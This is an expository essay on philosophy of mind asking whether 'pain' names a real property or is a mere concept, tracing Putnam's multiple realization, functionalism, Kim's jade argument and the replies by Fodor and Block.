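# Do Mental Concepts Pick Out Real Properties, or Only Group Things Usefully?

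## Properties, predicates and concepts

Philosophers of mind ask what, if anything, all creatures in pain have in common. A human with a burnt hand is in pain. Most people would say the same of an octopus with a torn arm, and some philosophers would say it of a robot with the right damage sensors and responses. The three differ greatly inside, since humans and octopuses evolved their brains separately and the robot has no nerves. They may still share a single feature, being in pain, which the phrase "is in pain" picks out. Or they may share only the phrase, with something different making it true in each case. A discovery about pain in humans is some guide to pain in octopuses if the two share one feature, but it may be no guide if they share only the phrase. The same question arises for "believes", "wants" and much of the rest of our vocabulary for minds.

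Stating the two options clearly requires four terms that everyday English tends to confuse. A *predicate* is a word or phrase that can be true of things, such as "is green" or "is in pain". A *concept* is what a predicate means, or the way a thinker groups things. Different concepts can group the same things. A standard example, which appears in *Properties* (1999) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is "has a heart" and "has kidneys", which are true of the same animals but seem to differ in meaning. A *property* is a feature that things have whether or not anyone has a word for it, as electrons had charge before there were physicists. A *kind* is a grouping whose members share enough to support scientific laws or explanations. Gold is a kind, but the things that weigh more than a kilogram do not form one, even though weighing more than a kilogram is a property.

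Two different concepts can pick out the same property. "Water" and "H2O" express different concepts, since people knew a great deal about water before anyone had heard of hydrogen, but on the usual view being water and being H2O are one property. Hilary Putnam used similar cases in *The Nature of Mental States*, first published in 1967 as *Psychological Predicates*. Some philosophers had argued that pain cannot be a brain state because a person can know that she is in pain while knowing nothing about her brain. Putnam replied that by the same reasoning temperature could not be the mean kinetic energy of molecules, because a person can know that the stove is hot without knowing that molecules exist. This reasoning establishes only that the concepts differ. To find out whether the properties also differ, one has to investigate pain or heat, not the meanings of the words.

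The concept "good" is an example of the reverse, a concept that people use correctly but whose property is in dispute. English speakers correctly call a sharp knife or a soft pillow good. Sharpness and softness are properties, but goodness may not be. G. E. Moore held that moral goodness is a simple, indefinable property, while A. J. Ayer held that the word "good", in its moral sense, expresses approval and names no property. They can disagree about this only because a word can be meaningful without expressing a property. A *mere concept*, as the term is used here, is one that people apply correctly but that doesn't correspond to any single property.

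### Sparse and abundant properties

How many mere concepts there are depends on how many properties there are, and on that point metaphysicians differ by an infinite margin.

David Armstrong (1989), in *Universals*, defended a *sparse* view. His term is "universal", by which he meant a feature that is strictly identical in each of the things that have it, and he denied that one can pass automatically from a predicate to a universal. Consider the predicate "has charge C or has mass M". One object has the charge and lacks the mass; another has the mass and lacks the charge. The predicate is true of both, but it would be odd to conclude that the two have something identical in them. Armstrong added a second reason, from causes. An object with charge C repels things with like charge, and it does so because of C. Having "C or M" adds nothing to what it can do. (He had no such quarrel with "C and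 M", where the same pair of features really is present in every instance.)

Many everyday words don't correspond to universals either, on Armstrong's view. He borrowed Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of games, which have no one thing in common, only overlapping likenesses. Suppose that one game has the features F, G, H and J, the next has G, H, J and K, and so on down to a fifth that has K, L, M and N. Each game closely resembles the next, but the first and last share no features, so nothing is common to all five. Even if every letter stands for a genuine universal, there is no universal of being a game. Armstrong recommended looking to science as a whole to find out which universals there are, and he suspected that they would largely be the properties of physics, such as mass and charge. He regarded "red" and "horse" as rough-and-ready classifications.

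The *abundant* view, at the other extreme, holds that every meaningful predicate has a corresponding property. David Lewis (1983) uses the word "property" in this broad sense in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*. For Lewis, a property is simply a class of things. The property of being a donkey is the class of all donkeys, including merely possible ones, and any other class is also a property, however miscellaneous its members. Since a collection always has more subclasses than members, there are even more properties than things, and Lewis thought there were infinitely many things. Elanor Taylor, in *Naturalness*, gives the example of a single neutrino. Its abundant properties include its spin and tiny rest mass, but also belonging to the set of neutrinos and tigers and having a name coined in 1933.

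Lewis himself noted a drawback of counting properties so generously. Any two things, however unlike, share infinitely many properties in this sense, so sharing one doesn't show that they are alike, and almost none of these properties affect what a thing can cause. He therefore marked off a small minority as *natural*. These are the properties that make things resemble each other when they share them, and that bear on causal powers. Naturalness comes in degrees. The property of being metallic may be fairly natural even if no single universal corresponds to it, because each metallic thing has one or another of a close-knit family of universals.

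Lewis used pain as one of his examples. He considered the statement that what is common to all who suffer pain is being in some state or other that occupies the pain role, presumably a different state in different cases. He took the statement to be true, and he thought that a theory of meaning needs some entity for the long phrase beginning with "being" to stand for. An abundant property can serve as that entity, but Lewis firmly rejected a universal to match the phrase. The same candidate therefore counts as an abundant property but not as a universal.

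The phrase "mere concept" is unstable in the same way. If properties are abundant, there are no mere concepts, so the claim that pain is one is false for reasons unrelated to pain. If properties are as sparse as Armstrong thought, mere concepts are common, and pain would be one alongside games, horses and the colour red, which is no cause for alarm. Some of the disagreement is about labels. George Bealer, whom Lewis cites as a partial ally, also recognises both an abundant and a sparse sort, but calls them "concepts" and "qualities" respectively. The claim about pain is interesting only under a standard between the extremes, one that horses might meet and "neutrino or tiger" would not, and it is hard to say what would justify choosing a particular standard.

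### Putnam's argument and functionalism

The reason for thinking that pain in particular might fail such a standard comes from the same paper by Putnam, though he drew a different conclusion from it. He was arguing against the identity theory of the 1950s, the view of J. J. C. Smart and others that sensations are brain processes. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, mental states were supposed to match brain states one to one, just as all water is H2O and all H2O is water.

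Putnam argued that the identity theorist has to find a physical and chemical state such that any organism is in pain if and only if its brain is in that state. The brains of mammals, reptiles and molluscs must all be capable of that state, since Putnam had no doubt that octopuses feel pain. The brain of a creature that cannot feel pain must not be capable of it. And the laws of nature must guarantee that any extraterrestrial capable of pain will have it too. Putnam did not call this impossible. The eyes of octopuses and mammals have almost the same structure although they evolved from different kinds of cells, and perhaps evolution everywhere produces the same physical basis for pain. But he called it "an ambitious hypothesis", and it is more ambitious still because the theory covers every psychological state. If "hungry" is true of both a mammal and an octopus while the underlying states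 differ, that one case refutes the theory. An identity theorist could reply that the relevant physical state is "this one or that one", but Putnam dismissed the move as ad hoc.

Putnam's argument is about likelihood, so its strength depends on the biology. Later critics have examined the supposed examples one at a time. In one, experimenters redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could still see to some extent, which looks like one ability with two different bases. But sceptics reply, according to the Open Encyclopedia, that the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones and that their auditory cortex had taken on some of the anatomy of visual cortex. This casts doubt both on whether the ability was the same and on whether its basis was relevantly different. The anatomical gap between mammals and octopuses is far wider, so Putnam's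 conclusion still looks reasonable there, though not certain.

Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism rather than a brain state. He pictured an organism as a machine with a table of instructions. For each internal state and each complete set of sensory inputs, the table gives the probabilities of the next state and of the various movements. It defines the internal states only by their relations to inputs, outputs and one another, and leaves open what they consist of. To be in pain is to have the right kind of organisation and to be receiving inputs of a special class. Putnam sketched this organisation as including sense organs that normally signal damage, an ordering of preferences in which those signals rank very low, and an ability to learn from experience. He also required that the organism have no parts organised in this way, so that a swarm of bees does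 not count as a single organism that feels pain.

Putnam's positive case starts from how people recognise such states. They judge an animal to be thirsty by what it does, and similar behaviour in two animals is better evidence of similar organisation than of similar chemistry. Putnam even allowed that the likeness between thirst in different species is an artefact of how people identify it, since they would not count an animal as thirsty unless it went looking for drink. This makes a shared organisation likely, but it also leaves room for the suspicion that the unity lies in our way of sorting animals. Putnam had little reason to worry about this, because he used "property" for anything that a predicate naturally represents, which is close to the abundant view.

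*Functionalism*, the general position that grew out of this proposal, defines a mental state by its *functional role*, meaning its typical causes and effects. A *realizer* is the physical state that plays the role in a given system, and *multiple realization* occurs when different physical states play the same role in different systems. Philosophers usually use "C-fibre firing", the activity of certain nerve fibres, as a stand-in for the human realizer of pain. In the octopus and the robot, some other physical state would play the role of pain.

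### The schema

A much simplified functional definition of pain runs as follows:

> x is in pain if and only if there is a property F such that x has F, damage causes F, and F causes wincing.

In symbols, with R(F) short for "damage causes F and F causes wincing":

> Pain(x) ↔ ∃F [F(x) ∧ R(F)]

Octopuses do not wince, so "wincing" has to stand for whatever a creature does to protect itself. Pain does not always produce such behaviour either, since an animal may put up with it to get something it wants more. A serious version would therefore define pain together with beliefs, desires and other states, though the short version is enough to show the structure. *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the fuller version, which refers to several unnamed states at once. A brain satisfies this definition if some set of its states stand in the required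 causal relations.

The words "there is a property F" in the schema ensure only that each creature in pain has some property that plays the role, not that the same property plays it in every creature in pain. Inferring the second claim from the first is the same mistake as inferring, from the fact that every child has a mother, that some woman is the mother of every child. If all three of our sufferers share a property, it has to be the one on the left of the schema, the property of having some property or other that plays the pain role.

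This is what functionalists mean by a *second-order property*. The label can confuse readers, because many logicians, and the Stanford Encyclopedia, use "second-order" for a property of properties. Marian David's *Kim's Functionalism* (1997) separates the two senses with an example. Suppose that being an Austrian is a quaint property. Then having a quaint property is a feature of every Austrian, whereas being a quaint property is a feature of the property of being an Austrian, and no person has it. Likewise, in the schema, R is true of C-fibre firing, which plays the role, whereas "is in pain" is true of the woman with the burnt hand, not of her nerve fibres. From here on, "second-order property" means the sort that the woman has.

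Jaegwon Kim, the Korean-American philosopher whose argument comes next, concluded that there is no such further property, only the concept and the various realizers.

### Not eliminativism

This view is easily confused with *eliminativism* about pain, the much more drastic position that nothing is or ever has been in pain. Eliminativists treat "is in pain" the way most people now treat "is a witch", in the sense of someone with magical powers. Courts convicted people of witchcraft, but the predicate was never true of anybody.

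On the mere-concept view, by contrast, "the octopus is in pain" can be true. Damage causes a state in the octopus that makes it protect itself, and the schema requires nothing more. Proponents deny only that "is in pain" picks out the same property in the octopus as in the human. Similarly, nobody concludes that there are no games because there is no universal of gamehood. The mere-concept view is also narrower than conceptualism, the old doctrine that mind-independent universals do not exist and that concepts play their role instead. Someone who calls pain a mere concept is contrasting it with real properties, which on this view are the realizers.

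The difference between eliminativism and the mere-concept view matters a great deal to a vet deciding whether to give an octopus an anaesthetic. An eliminativist has to tell her that there is no pain to relieve. A defender of the mere-concept view can agree that there is pain, and would warn her only that a drug that works in humans may act on a state the octopus does not have.

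## Kim's argument from jade

Putnam persuaded a large majority of philosophers of mind that psychology does not reduce to neuroscience or physics, and many of them concluded that it is an independent science with its own laws. Kim did not dispute that pain has many different realizers, but he thought his colleagues had drawn the wrong conclusion from this. If those realizers are as unlike as everyone supposed, he argued, it is doubtful that psychology has any single thing called pain to study. His main target was the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had formulated the standard argument for psychology's independence.

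### Fodor on money and minds

Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, started from the usual account of what it takes to reduce one science to another. The special sciences are all those other than physics, such as economics and psychology. Suppose that one of them has a law to the effect that S₁ situations bring about S₂ situations. To reduce it, a physicist must find a physical predicate that is true of exactly the S₁ situations, another that is true of exactly the S₂ situations, and a physical law that connects the two:

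> Special law: S₁ → S₂
>
> Bridge laws: S₁ ↔ P₁ and S₂ ↔ P₂
>
> Physical law: P₁ → P₂

The bridge laws work like a dictionary. With their help one can derive the special law from the physical one.

Fodor doubted that such dictionaries exist. His example was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. The law is about monetary exchanges, which people can make by handing over strings of wampum or dollar bills, or by signing a cheque. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered all of them would be what Fodor called "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unlike things joined by "or". He saw no chance that such a list would appear in a law of physics. It would be like the predicate "is moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower", which is true of many events but of no interest to any science. Fodor used "kind" to mean, roughly, a predicate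 that occurs in the laws of some science. Monetary exchange is therefore a kind in economics with no matching kind in physics. He expected the same of psychological kinds, especially if machines could one day have a psychology without neurons.

Fodor thought we would still need psychology even if brains were on the outside, where anyone could look at them, because neurology would not sort events in the way psychology requires.

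If P₁ always brings about Q₁, and P₂ always brings about Q₂, then "P₁ or P₂" always brings about "Q₁ or Q₂". Fodor needed a reason to deny that this is also a law and that the two disjunctions are kinds. He gave an example. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and it is a law that friction causes heat, but it hardly seems a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat. Most readers will agree, but the example does not explain why. Fodor admitted that he had defined kinds in terms of laws and did not know how to avoid the circularity.

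Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, pressed him on this point. To call a disjunction wild, Kim wrote, is "to label a problem, not to offer a diagnosis of it". If wild disjunctions are not kinds because they do not occur in laws, and do not occur in laws because they are not kinds, the explanation is circular and does not identify what is wrong with them. Kim thought that they did have a defect, and that pain would share it.

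### Jade and emeralds

The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different molecular structures. Before anyone knew this, "jade is green" would have looked like a law about one kind of stone, supported by millions of green samples. Now it looks like two laws combined, "jadeite is green" and "nephrite is green". Some jade is white or lavender, but the example works well enough if we ignore this.

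The combined statement still behaves like a law in one respect. If the pebble in your hand were jade, it would be green, because it would have to be one of the two minerals and both are green. But laws are also supposed to be projectible, which means that the observed cases give us reason to expect the same of the next one. Not every true generalisation is projectible. We can establish that all the coins in a pocket are copper by looking at every coin, but a law covers an unlimited number of cases, so scientists have to rely on a sample.

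Kim then asks us to imagine checking the records and finding that all those millions of green samples were jadeite. Each is a piece of green jade, so each is a positive instance of "jade is green". But we would have strong support only for the law that jadeite is green and no evidence for the law that nephrite is green, so it would be wrong to go on calling "jade is green" well confirmed.

Kim backs this up with a general argument, which Ned Block's *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (1996) illustrates with a medical example. Suppose doctors have 50,000 records of people with rheumatoid arthritis, and ibuprofen helped every one of them. Everyone who has arthritis also has "arthritis or lupus". If that predicate were projectible, the same records would confirm that ibuprofen helps everyone who has arthritis or lupus, which implies that it helps everyone who has lupus. The doctors would then have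 good evidence for a lupus treatment without having seen any lupus patients.

The argument relies on the principle that whatever follows from a well-confirmed statement is itself well confirmed. Kim is careful here, because evidence for a statement is not always evidence for each of its consequences. If "well confirmed" means highly probable, though, the principle is safe, since no statement can be more probable than something it entails:

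> P(ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus) ≤ P(ibuprofen helps everyone with lupus)

If the arthritis records leave the right-hand side low, the left-hand side must be low too, however many records there are.

One objection is that the same argument would undermine any law. Every emerald is either African or non-African, so "emeralds are green" is also two generalisations run together, and by this reasoning we could learn nothing about Colombian emeralds from African samples. Kim replies that any property can be described with an "or", and that the description causes trouble only when the things on either side of it are not similar in a way that lets us reason from one to the other. We believe that African and non-African emeralds are similar in this way, and that jadeite and nephrite are not. Kim therefore accepts that some disjunctive properties may be perfectly good properties,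 but denies that "P or Q" qualifies merely because P and Q do.

This is a good answer, but it makes the rest of his argument depend on judgements of similarity, which for minerals come from chemistry. We trust the African sample because we think that a mineral's microstructure determines its observable properties and that emeralds have the same microstructure everywhere. If mineralogists discovered that African emeralds were chemically peculiar, we would stop trusting the sample. So to decide whether pain is more like jade or emerald, we need to know what similarities between pains would justify generalizing from some pains to others, as shared microstructure does for stones.

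### Sharp pains and anxious Martians

Kim supposes for simplicity that pain has three realizers, Nₕ in humans, Nᵣ in reptiles and Nₘ in Martians. (A longer list, or an endless one, would make no difference to him.) If these are the only realizers that the laws of nature allow, then those laws guarantee that

> x is in pain ↔ x has Nₕ or Nᵣ or Nₘ

Fodor says the list on the right-hand side is too motley to be a kind. But "pain," on the left-hand side, is true of exactly the same creatures in every situation the laws of nature permit. Kim asks why pain is not equally motley, since using one word for the whole list does not make its items more alike.

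Kim needs the laws of nature to guarantee this claim, but the claim need not itself be a law. Block therefore dismisses as a red herring the objection that laws cannot contain disjunctions of dissimilar properties. If it is a law that metals expand when heated, then the laws of nature also guarantee that every metal either expands when heated or is made of green cheese. No physicist would call the second statement a law, but it cannot be false while the laws hold.

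Another way to resist the argument is Fodor's claim that we cannot swap equivalent expressions after "it is a law that", just as we cannot swap "water" and "H2O" after "Ann believes that". We can explain why the swap fails for belief, since Ann may know no chemistry, but Kim complains that Fodor gives no comparable explanation for laws.

Block points out, however, that in the ordinary sense, whether a person may project a predicate depends on what she knows. Someone who has never heard of the equivalence could reasonably project "is in pain" while refusing to project the disjunction. Kim therefore needs a more objective notion of projectibility, on which whether evidence supports a conclusion does not depend on what anyone knows. Block grants him one for the sake of argument, but it is not obvious how to define it.

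The equivalence could also serve Fodor. If pain is a respectable kind, perhaps the disjunction is one too, despite appearances. Kim thinks it more natural to reason in the other direction, because most functionalists accept what he calls the Physical Realization Thesis. According to this thesis, mental states occur only where the right physical conditions are present, and the regularities among mental states hold because of regularities among their physical realizers. This is the counterpart of our belief that microstructure determines the properties of minerals. (Kim also has a separate argument from causal powers, based on the principle that each instance of pain has exactly the powers of its physical realizer.)

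Kim's example is the generalisation that sharp pains administered at random intervals cause anxiety. Suppose that experiments have confirmed it thoroughly in humans. It holds for humans because of how their brains are wired, and Martian brains are wired differently. Kim concludes that the human experiments alone do not justify expecting such pains to make Martians anxious, just as many green samples of jadeite do not justify expecting nephrite to be green.

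One problem with the example, which Kim acknowledges in a footnote, is that some functionalists define pain by the whole of a psychological theory. If that theory includes the link with anxiety, then a Martian whose state does not make it anxious is not in pain, and "sharp pains cause anxiety" is true of Martians by definition. The jade example has the same problem, since Kim himself says that people decide what to call jade partly by its colour. Features outside the definition avoid the problem. Morphine relieves human pain, for instance, but nobody would expect it to work on a Martian merely because the Martian was in pain. Kim is plainly right about morphine but less clearly right about anxiety, even if anxiety is not part of the definition, because a creature that uses pain to avoid injury might well have some use for anxiety too. Block similarly argues that evolution can produce similar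 psychology in dissimilar brains.

As Block sets out, Kim's reasoning forces Fodor to accept either that pain and the disjunction are both kinds or that neither is. If both are kinds, the bridge law connects a kind to a kind, and Fodor loses his objection to reducing psychology. If neither is a kind, he loses the general science of pain that he wanted to protect.

### One psychology for each species

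Giving up a general science of pain does not mean giving up psychology. Kim proposes what he calls *local reduction*, in which the bridge laws apply only to creatures with a particular physical structure:

> If x is human, then: x is in pain ↔ x has Nₕ

Similar laws would hold for reptiles and Martians, with Nᵣ and Nₘ. Within each group, the connection has to run in both directions. Kim explains why by imagining an engineer building a machine with a certain psychology. She has to control both when the machine is in pain and when it is not. A physical state that always produces pain is not enough for this, because the machine might also be in pain when that state is absent.

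Given the human bridge laws, neuroscientists could in principle derive the laws of human psychology from those of human neurology. If Martians obeyed the same psychological laws, a Martian neuroscientist could derive them too, but from different physical facts. Fodor had already said that the point of reduction was to explain the physical mechanisms behind the laws of the special sciences, and that these mechanisms might vary from case to case. Kim thinks that such explanations are reductions, if anything is, and that Fodor failed to see this because he had only uniform reductions in mind.

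On this view, human psychology and Martian psychology can both succeed, and anyone who wants a psychology of all creatures can combine the separate ones, provided they are careful with their inductions. Kim concludes that psychology "remains scientific, though perhaps not a science". Fodor had warned against this sort of arrangement in 1974. If economists recognised a different kind of money for every physical form money takes, they might have laws without exceptions, but they could no longer say anything about money as such. Kim would reply that this is a loss only if there is something general and true to say, and that Fodor had assumed there is.

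A more practical worry is that a species may be too large a group. Human brains differ from one another, and each changes with age and injury. Block gives the example of reading, which different people's brains are known to implement differently. Kim answers first that neuroscientists look for neural bases in humans generally, so they evidently expect human brains to be similar enough for this research to be worthwhile. He calls this similarity a fortunate fact, though he adds that people are probably less alike than Chevrolets of the same model. Second, if the differences proved too large, one could move to smaller groups, or to individuals, since each person's psychology would still depend on his or her own brain. Block takes this second answer to its limit, where the kind in his own case would be "Ned-pain", or even "Ned-pain-now", rather than human pain.

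Kim can always retreat to smaller groups, but doing so affects which mental concepts pick out properties. Suppose humans have two very different realizers of pain. By Kim's reasoning, "human pain" would then be like "jade", and only two narrower concepts, one for each realizer, could pick out a property. He can justifiably treat human pain as a real property only to the extent that neuroscientists find a common mechanism for it.

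### What do all pains have in common?

Block had objected to species-by-species reductions some years earlier. He wrote that they avoid the main question, which is what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them pains. Derk Pereboom and Hilary Kornblith, whom Kim also quotes, argued more strongly that if human pain is one thing and canine pain another, the two have nothing in common, and that this is just a form of eliminativism.

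Kim answers that pains do have something in common: their pattern of causes and effects. They may share nothing internal beyond this, but a functionalist can't object, because functionalists define pain by that pattern alone. Block illustrates what is odd about this answer with Fodor's example of a question from an old advertisement, "What makes Wheaties the breakfast of champions?" One answer is that lots of champions eat it, which is true but only tells us what the phrase means. A nutritionist might instead answer that it contains certain vitamins. Kim's answer about pain is like the first one, and he thinks pain has no answer like the nutritionist's.

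Kim quickly sets aside a reply that many readers will want to make, which is that all pains have in common that they hurt. People who think of pain in this way, he says, would reject any reduction of it, even if exactly one brain state accompanied pain in every creature in the universe. That is a fair reply to Block, Pereboom and Kornblith, whom he takes to be arguing as functionalists, but it also limits his conclusion. If the feeling of pain is a real feature that humans and octopuses share, then there is a property of pain, whatever its realizers are like. Block himself believes that pain has no functional definition and thinks this alone shows that Kim cannot be right in general, but he puts the point aside so that his reply doesn't depend on a disputed view of consciousness. Kim's argument is therefore more convincing for beliefs and memories, which are more plausibly defined by what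 they do, than for pain, his own main example.

Kim describes two options for those who accept the functionalist starting point. One is to allow disjunctive kinds, so that pain is the property of having Nₕ or Nᵣ or Nₘ. This property is untidy, but it is physical and all pains have it. The other is to say that "pain" does not pick out a property. People who use the word "jade" share a concept because they share criteria for applying the word, such as hardness and colour, but no single mineral kind corresponds to that concept. On this view, people likewise share criteria for applying "pain", and these may well be functional, but the word picks out no single property. Kim calls this "mental property irrealism".

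Kim admits that irrealism is in a sense a form of eliminativism, since it does away with pain as a general property. But it keeps human pain and canine pain. Kim groups pain with jade, tables and adding machines, not with witches or phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning things. Tables exist even though there are no scientific laws about tables as such.

Kim calls irrealism the more satisfying approach in some ways, but he says near the end of the paper that he is not interested in promoting either option and that most of us will find the choice troubling. He wanted to work out what follows if pain really does have wildly different realizers. A reader who dislikes both options can therefore take them as a reason to re-examine the claim that the realizers are so different, and Kim says at the beginning that his argument may have that effect.

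### Fodor's reply

Fodor returned to the subject in a 1997 paper. According to Sofia Livi's study of the whole exchange, *Fodor, Kim e l'autonomia delle scienze cognitive* (2021), he attacked both the jade example and the comparison with pain.

Fodor pointed out that a bad sample can mislead us about genuine kinds too. If a botanist studies only the oaks on one small part of a hill, her results may not hold for oaks in general, but nobody concludes that oaks are not a kind. Perhaps the collector who brought back only jadeite had taken a bad sample of jade. Livi finds this part of the reply fairly convincing, and it shows that one failed projection is not enough to disqualify a kind. But the cases differ because the botanist can usually learn something about the oaks on one hillside by studying those on another. Samples of nephrite would fill the gap in the jade records, but on Kim's assumptions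 we would learn nothing more about jadeite from them. The doctors with 50,000 arthritis records are in the same position with lupus. Fodor has shown that the difference is one of degree, since even oaks vary with the soil, but he has not shown that it is unimportant.

Fodor's more ambitious reply to the comparison is that jade is a *disjunctive* property, whereas pain is a *disjunctively realized* one. To be jade, a thing must be one of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite. If someone melted down a bottle and produced glass that looked exactly like jade, it would not be jade, because it would be neither mineral. In Fodor's view this is as necessary as the fact that water is H2O. To be pain, a state must fit a functional description, so the list of realizers is open. If we met an alien with an entirely new state that fitted the description, we would say that the alien was in pain. Fodor concluded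 that pains can be alike for the purposes of scientific law under their functional description, even though their realizers are physically unlike. He also concluded that a functionalist can consistently deny that there are laws about jade but affirm that there are laws about pain.

Block, who is not a reductionist, was not persuaded. He doubts the claim about jade. If geologists found a new stone with all the familiar properties of jade, he thinks we might well call it a third type of jade. He thinks we exclude the glass only because it is not a stone or because people have always classed glass separately. More importantly, Kim's argument depends on the realizers being unlike one another, and an open list doesn't make them more alike. If anything, an open list makes matters worse for Fodor, because it is harder to project from known cases to members that nobody has yet described.

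Block seems right about this. Fodor has found a real difference between jade and pain, because what counts as a pain is determined by something other than a list. But a rule for deciding what belongs in a group does not ensure that its members have anything else in common. Things that weigh more than a kilogram satisfy a clear rule but do not form a kind. To show that pain is projectible, Fodor needs evidence that creatures that satisfy the functional description are also alike in other ways.

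Fodor thought that such evidence was everywhere. On Livi's account, he argued that the existence of the special sciences is evidence of reliable large-scale regularities whose underlying mechanisms are physically diverse, and that engineers depend on something similar when they improve a device by changing what it is made of. He conceded that he could not explain how this is possible, or, as he put it, why there is anything except physics. But he thought that philosophers should not rule it out in advance: "only God gets to decide whether there are laws about pains". Barry Loewer (2009), in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, finds that Fodor wavers on whether the independence of the special sciences concerns only what we can know and explain, or how the world itself is built. Loewer thinks that the second version in a sense answers Fodor's question, but he calls it immensely implausible.

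Kim never accepted that the regularities existed in the form Fodor needed. In a later paper, which Livi dates to 2010, he objected that one has to consider every realizer the laws of nature allow, not just those in our own region of space and time. He thought their variety would be dizzying. Where unlike creatures do obey the same psychological law, he attributed this to causal similarities among their realizers.

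But this last reply gives Fodor some of what he wanted. If the realizers of pain in humans and octopuses are similar enough to support the same laws, then for those laws pain is less like jade than like emeralds, which we expect to be green wherever they are found. Neither the existence of economics nor the absence of Martians settles whether the realizers are that similar. It would help to take a finding about human pain that is not part of the definition, such as how long an injured person goes on guarding a wound after it has healed, and check whether it also holds for the octopus.

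## Does "having some state that plays the pain role" name a further property?

Kim's argument from jade depends on how much the realizers of pain differ from one another, which only biologists can find out. He later gave a shorter argument that needs no biology, first in "The Mind-Body Problem: Taking Stock after Forty Years" (1997) and then in his book *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). Functionalists hold that to be in pain is to have some property or other that plays the pain role. Kim replied that "some property or other" only refers in a general way to properties we already had, so "having some property or other that plays the pain role" does not name a new one.

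Kim had a larger reason for wanting this result. The book's main claim, as he put it in his *Précis of Jaegwon Kim. Mind in a Physical World*, is that physicalists, who hold that everything is ultimately physical, must reduce mental states to physical states if they want mental states to have effects. If pain were a further property in addition to its realizers, physicalists would have to find something it causes that the realizers don't already cause.

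### No extra suspect

Kim defines each second-order property by a set of ordinary, first-order properties and a condition that some of them meet. In *Second Order Properties*, Gozzano gives the example of primary colours. The set is all the colours, and the condition is that a colour produces the whole visible spectrum when mixed with the other primaries. Red, green and blue meet this condition. A lamp that has a primary colour is red, green or blue, and it doesn't seem to need a further colour, "primary". For pain, the set is the physical properties of creatures, and the condition is playing the pain role.

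Kim's own illustration is a murder. Someone murdered Jones, and the only suspects are Smith, Gonzales and Wang. Nobody would add a fourth person to the list, called "the someone who did it", or a disjunctive person called Smith-or-Gonzales-or-Wang. To quantify over things is to say that some of them, or all of them, meet a condition, and this doesn't bring any more of them into existence. "By quantifying over properties, we cannot create new properties", Kim wrote, any more than we can create people by quantifying over people. (In the 1998 book the suspects are Smith, Jones and Wang, so Gozzano has to assume that there are two Joneses and rule out suicide.)

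Kim therefore preferred to speak of second-order concepts or *designators* instead of second-order properties. A designator is an expression that picks something out. "The head of state" picks out a king in Spain and a president in France, but it has the same meaning in both cases. On Kim's view, "pain" likewise picks out one physical property in humans and another in octopuses. Bliss and Fernández (2008), in *Causal Inheritance and Second-Order Properties*, describe a view of this sort, on which all properties are first-order but we refer to some of them with second-order predicates.

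The view has a history in Australian materialism. In a review of *Qualia and Mental Causation in a Physical World*, Stoljar jokingly calls Kim an Australian materialist, though Kim is neither Australian nor a materialist. Australian materialists argue from the meaning of the word "pain" that pain is whatever property has certain causes and effects. They add that some physical property in fact has those causes and effects, and conclude that pain is that property.

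"The property that plays the pain role" and "the property of having some property that plays the pain role" are easy to confuse, but identifying pain with one or the other has different consequences. If pain is the property that plays the role, which in humans is C-fibre firing, then pain makes people wince because C-fibre firing does. But an octopus without C-fibres cannot then have the property that humans have. If pain is the property of having some such property, the octopus can have it too, but it is hard to see what this shared property causes. Bliss and Fernández conclude that neither reading accounts for both multiple realization and the effects of mental states.

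### An octopus and three realizers

Suppose that pain has three realizers, P₁ in humans, P₂ in octopuses and P₃ in robots. Let s be the octopus with the torn arm, which has P₂. Let R(F, s) be short for "F plays the pain role in s", and let M be the disputed second-order property, if there is such a thing. We can then make three claims about the octopus:

> Second-order claim: ∃F [F(s) ∧ R(F, s)]
>
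> Disjunctive claim: P₁(s) ∨ P₂(s) ∨ P₃(s)
>
> Realizer claim: P₂(s)

Kim and the functionalists agree that all three claims are true. They disagree about whether the second-order claim adds anything to the other two, so it matters which claims follow from which.

| From | To | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Realizer claim | Disjunctive claim | Yes, by logic alone |
| Disjunctive claim | Realizer claim | No, since s might have P₁ or P₃ instead |
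| Realizer claim | Second-order claim | Only if P₂ plays the pain role in s |
| Second-order claim | Realizer claim | No, since something else might play the role |
| Disjunctive claim | Second-order claim | Only if whichever of the three s has plays the role in s |
| Second-order claim | Disjunctive claim | Only if nothing besides the three can play the role in s |

Kim seems to ignore this in a passage of his 1997 paper, where he explains why a creature with the right physical property, P, always has the mental property, M, too. He says that having M consists in having a property with certain causes and effects, and that P is such a property in systems like this one. He concludes that for these systems having M "is just having P", and that M does not magically emerge from P.

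Marian David, whose *Kim's Functionalism* is a reply to that paper, finds the argument close to incoherent if taken literally. If M were identical with both P₁ and P₂, then P₁ and P₂ would be identical with each other, but we began by supposing that they differ. Adding "for these systems" does not help, because identity doesn't vary from place to place, just as Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens in every country. Kim himself says a few pages later that M is not identical with its realizers. David thinks Kim wanted readers to conclude that there is no M.

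Kim's sentence makes sense if we read "M" as a designator. Similarly, "In Spain, the head of state is the king" is clear and does not imply that the king of Spain is the president of France. But to read Kim's sentence this way, we must already assume that "pain" is a designator, which is what Kim was trying to establish.

David offers the functionalist another reading, on which "consists in" expresses entailment. If being A guarantees being B, then bringing about A is enough to bring about B. A painter who makes a door red thereby makes it coloured. We might say that the door's being coloured consists in its being red, but the two are not identical, since a blue door is also coloured. Likewise, if the octopus has P₂ and P₂ plays the pain role in it, then it must have some property that plays the pain role. The entailment explains just as well as identity would why M always accompanies its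 realizers, and it gives no reason to deny that M exists.

### The fact that someone did it

Kim's murder case belongs to a different argument in the same paper. He says that for the octopus to have M is for it to have P₁ or have P₂ or have P₃, and that this disjunctive fact does not require a disjunctive property. Gozzano quotes Kim's comparison with a woman who ate a hamburger or a hot dog, where it doesn't follow that there are disjunctive snacks. Kim therefore thinks we can state the whole truth about the octopus without treating M as a property.

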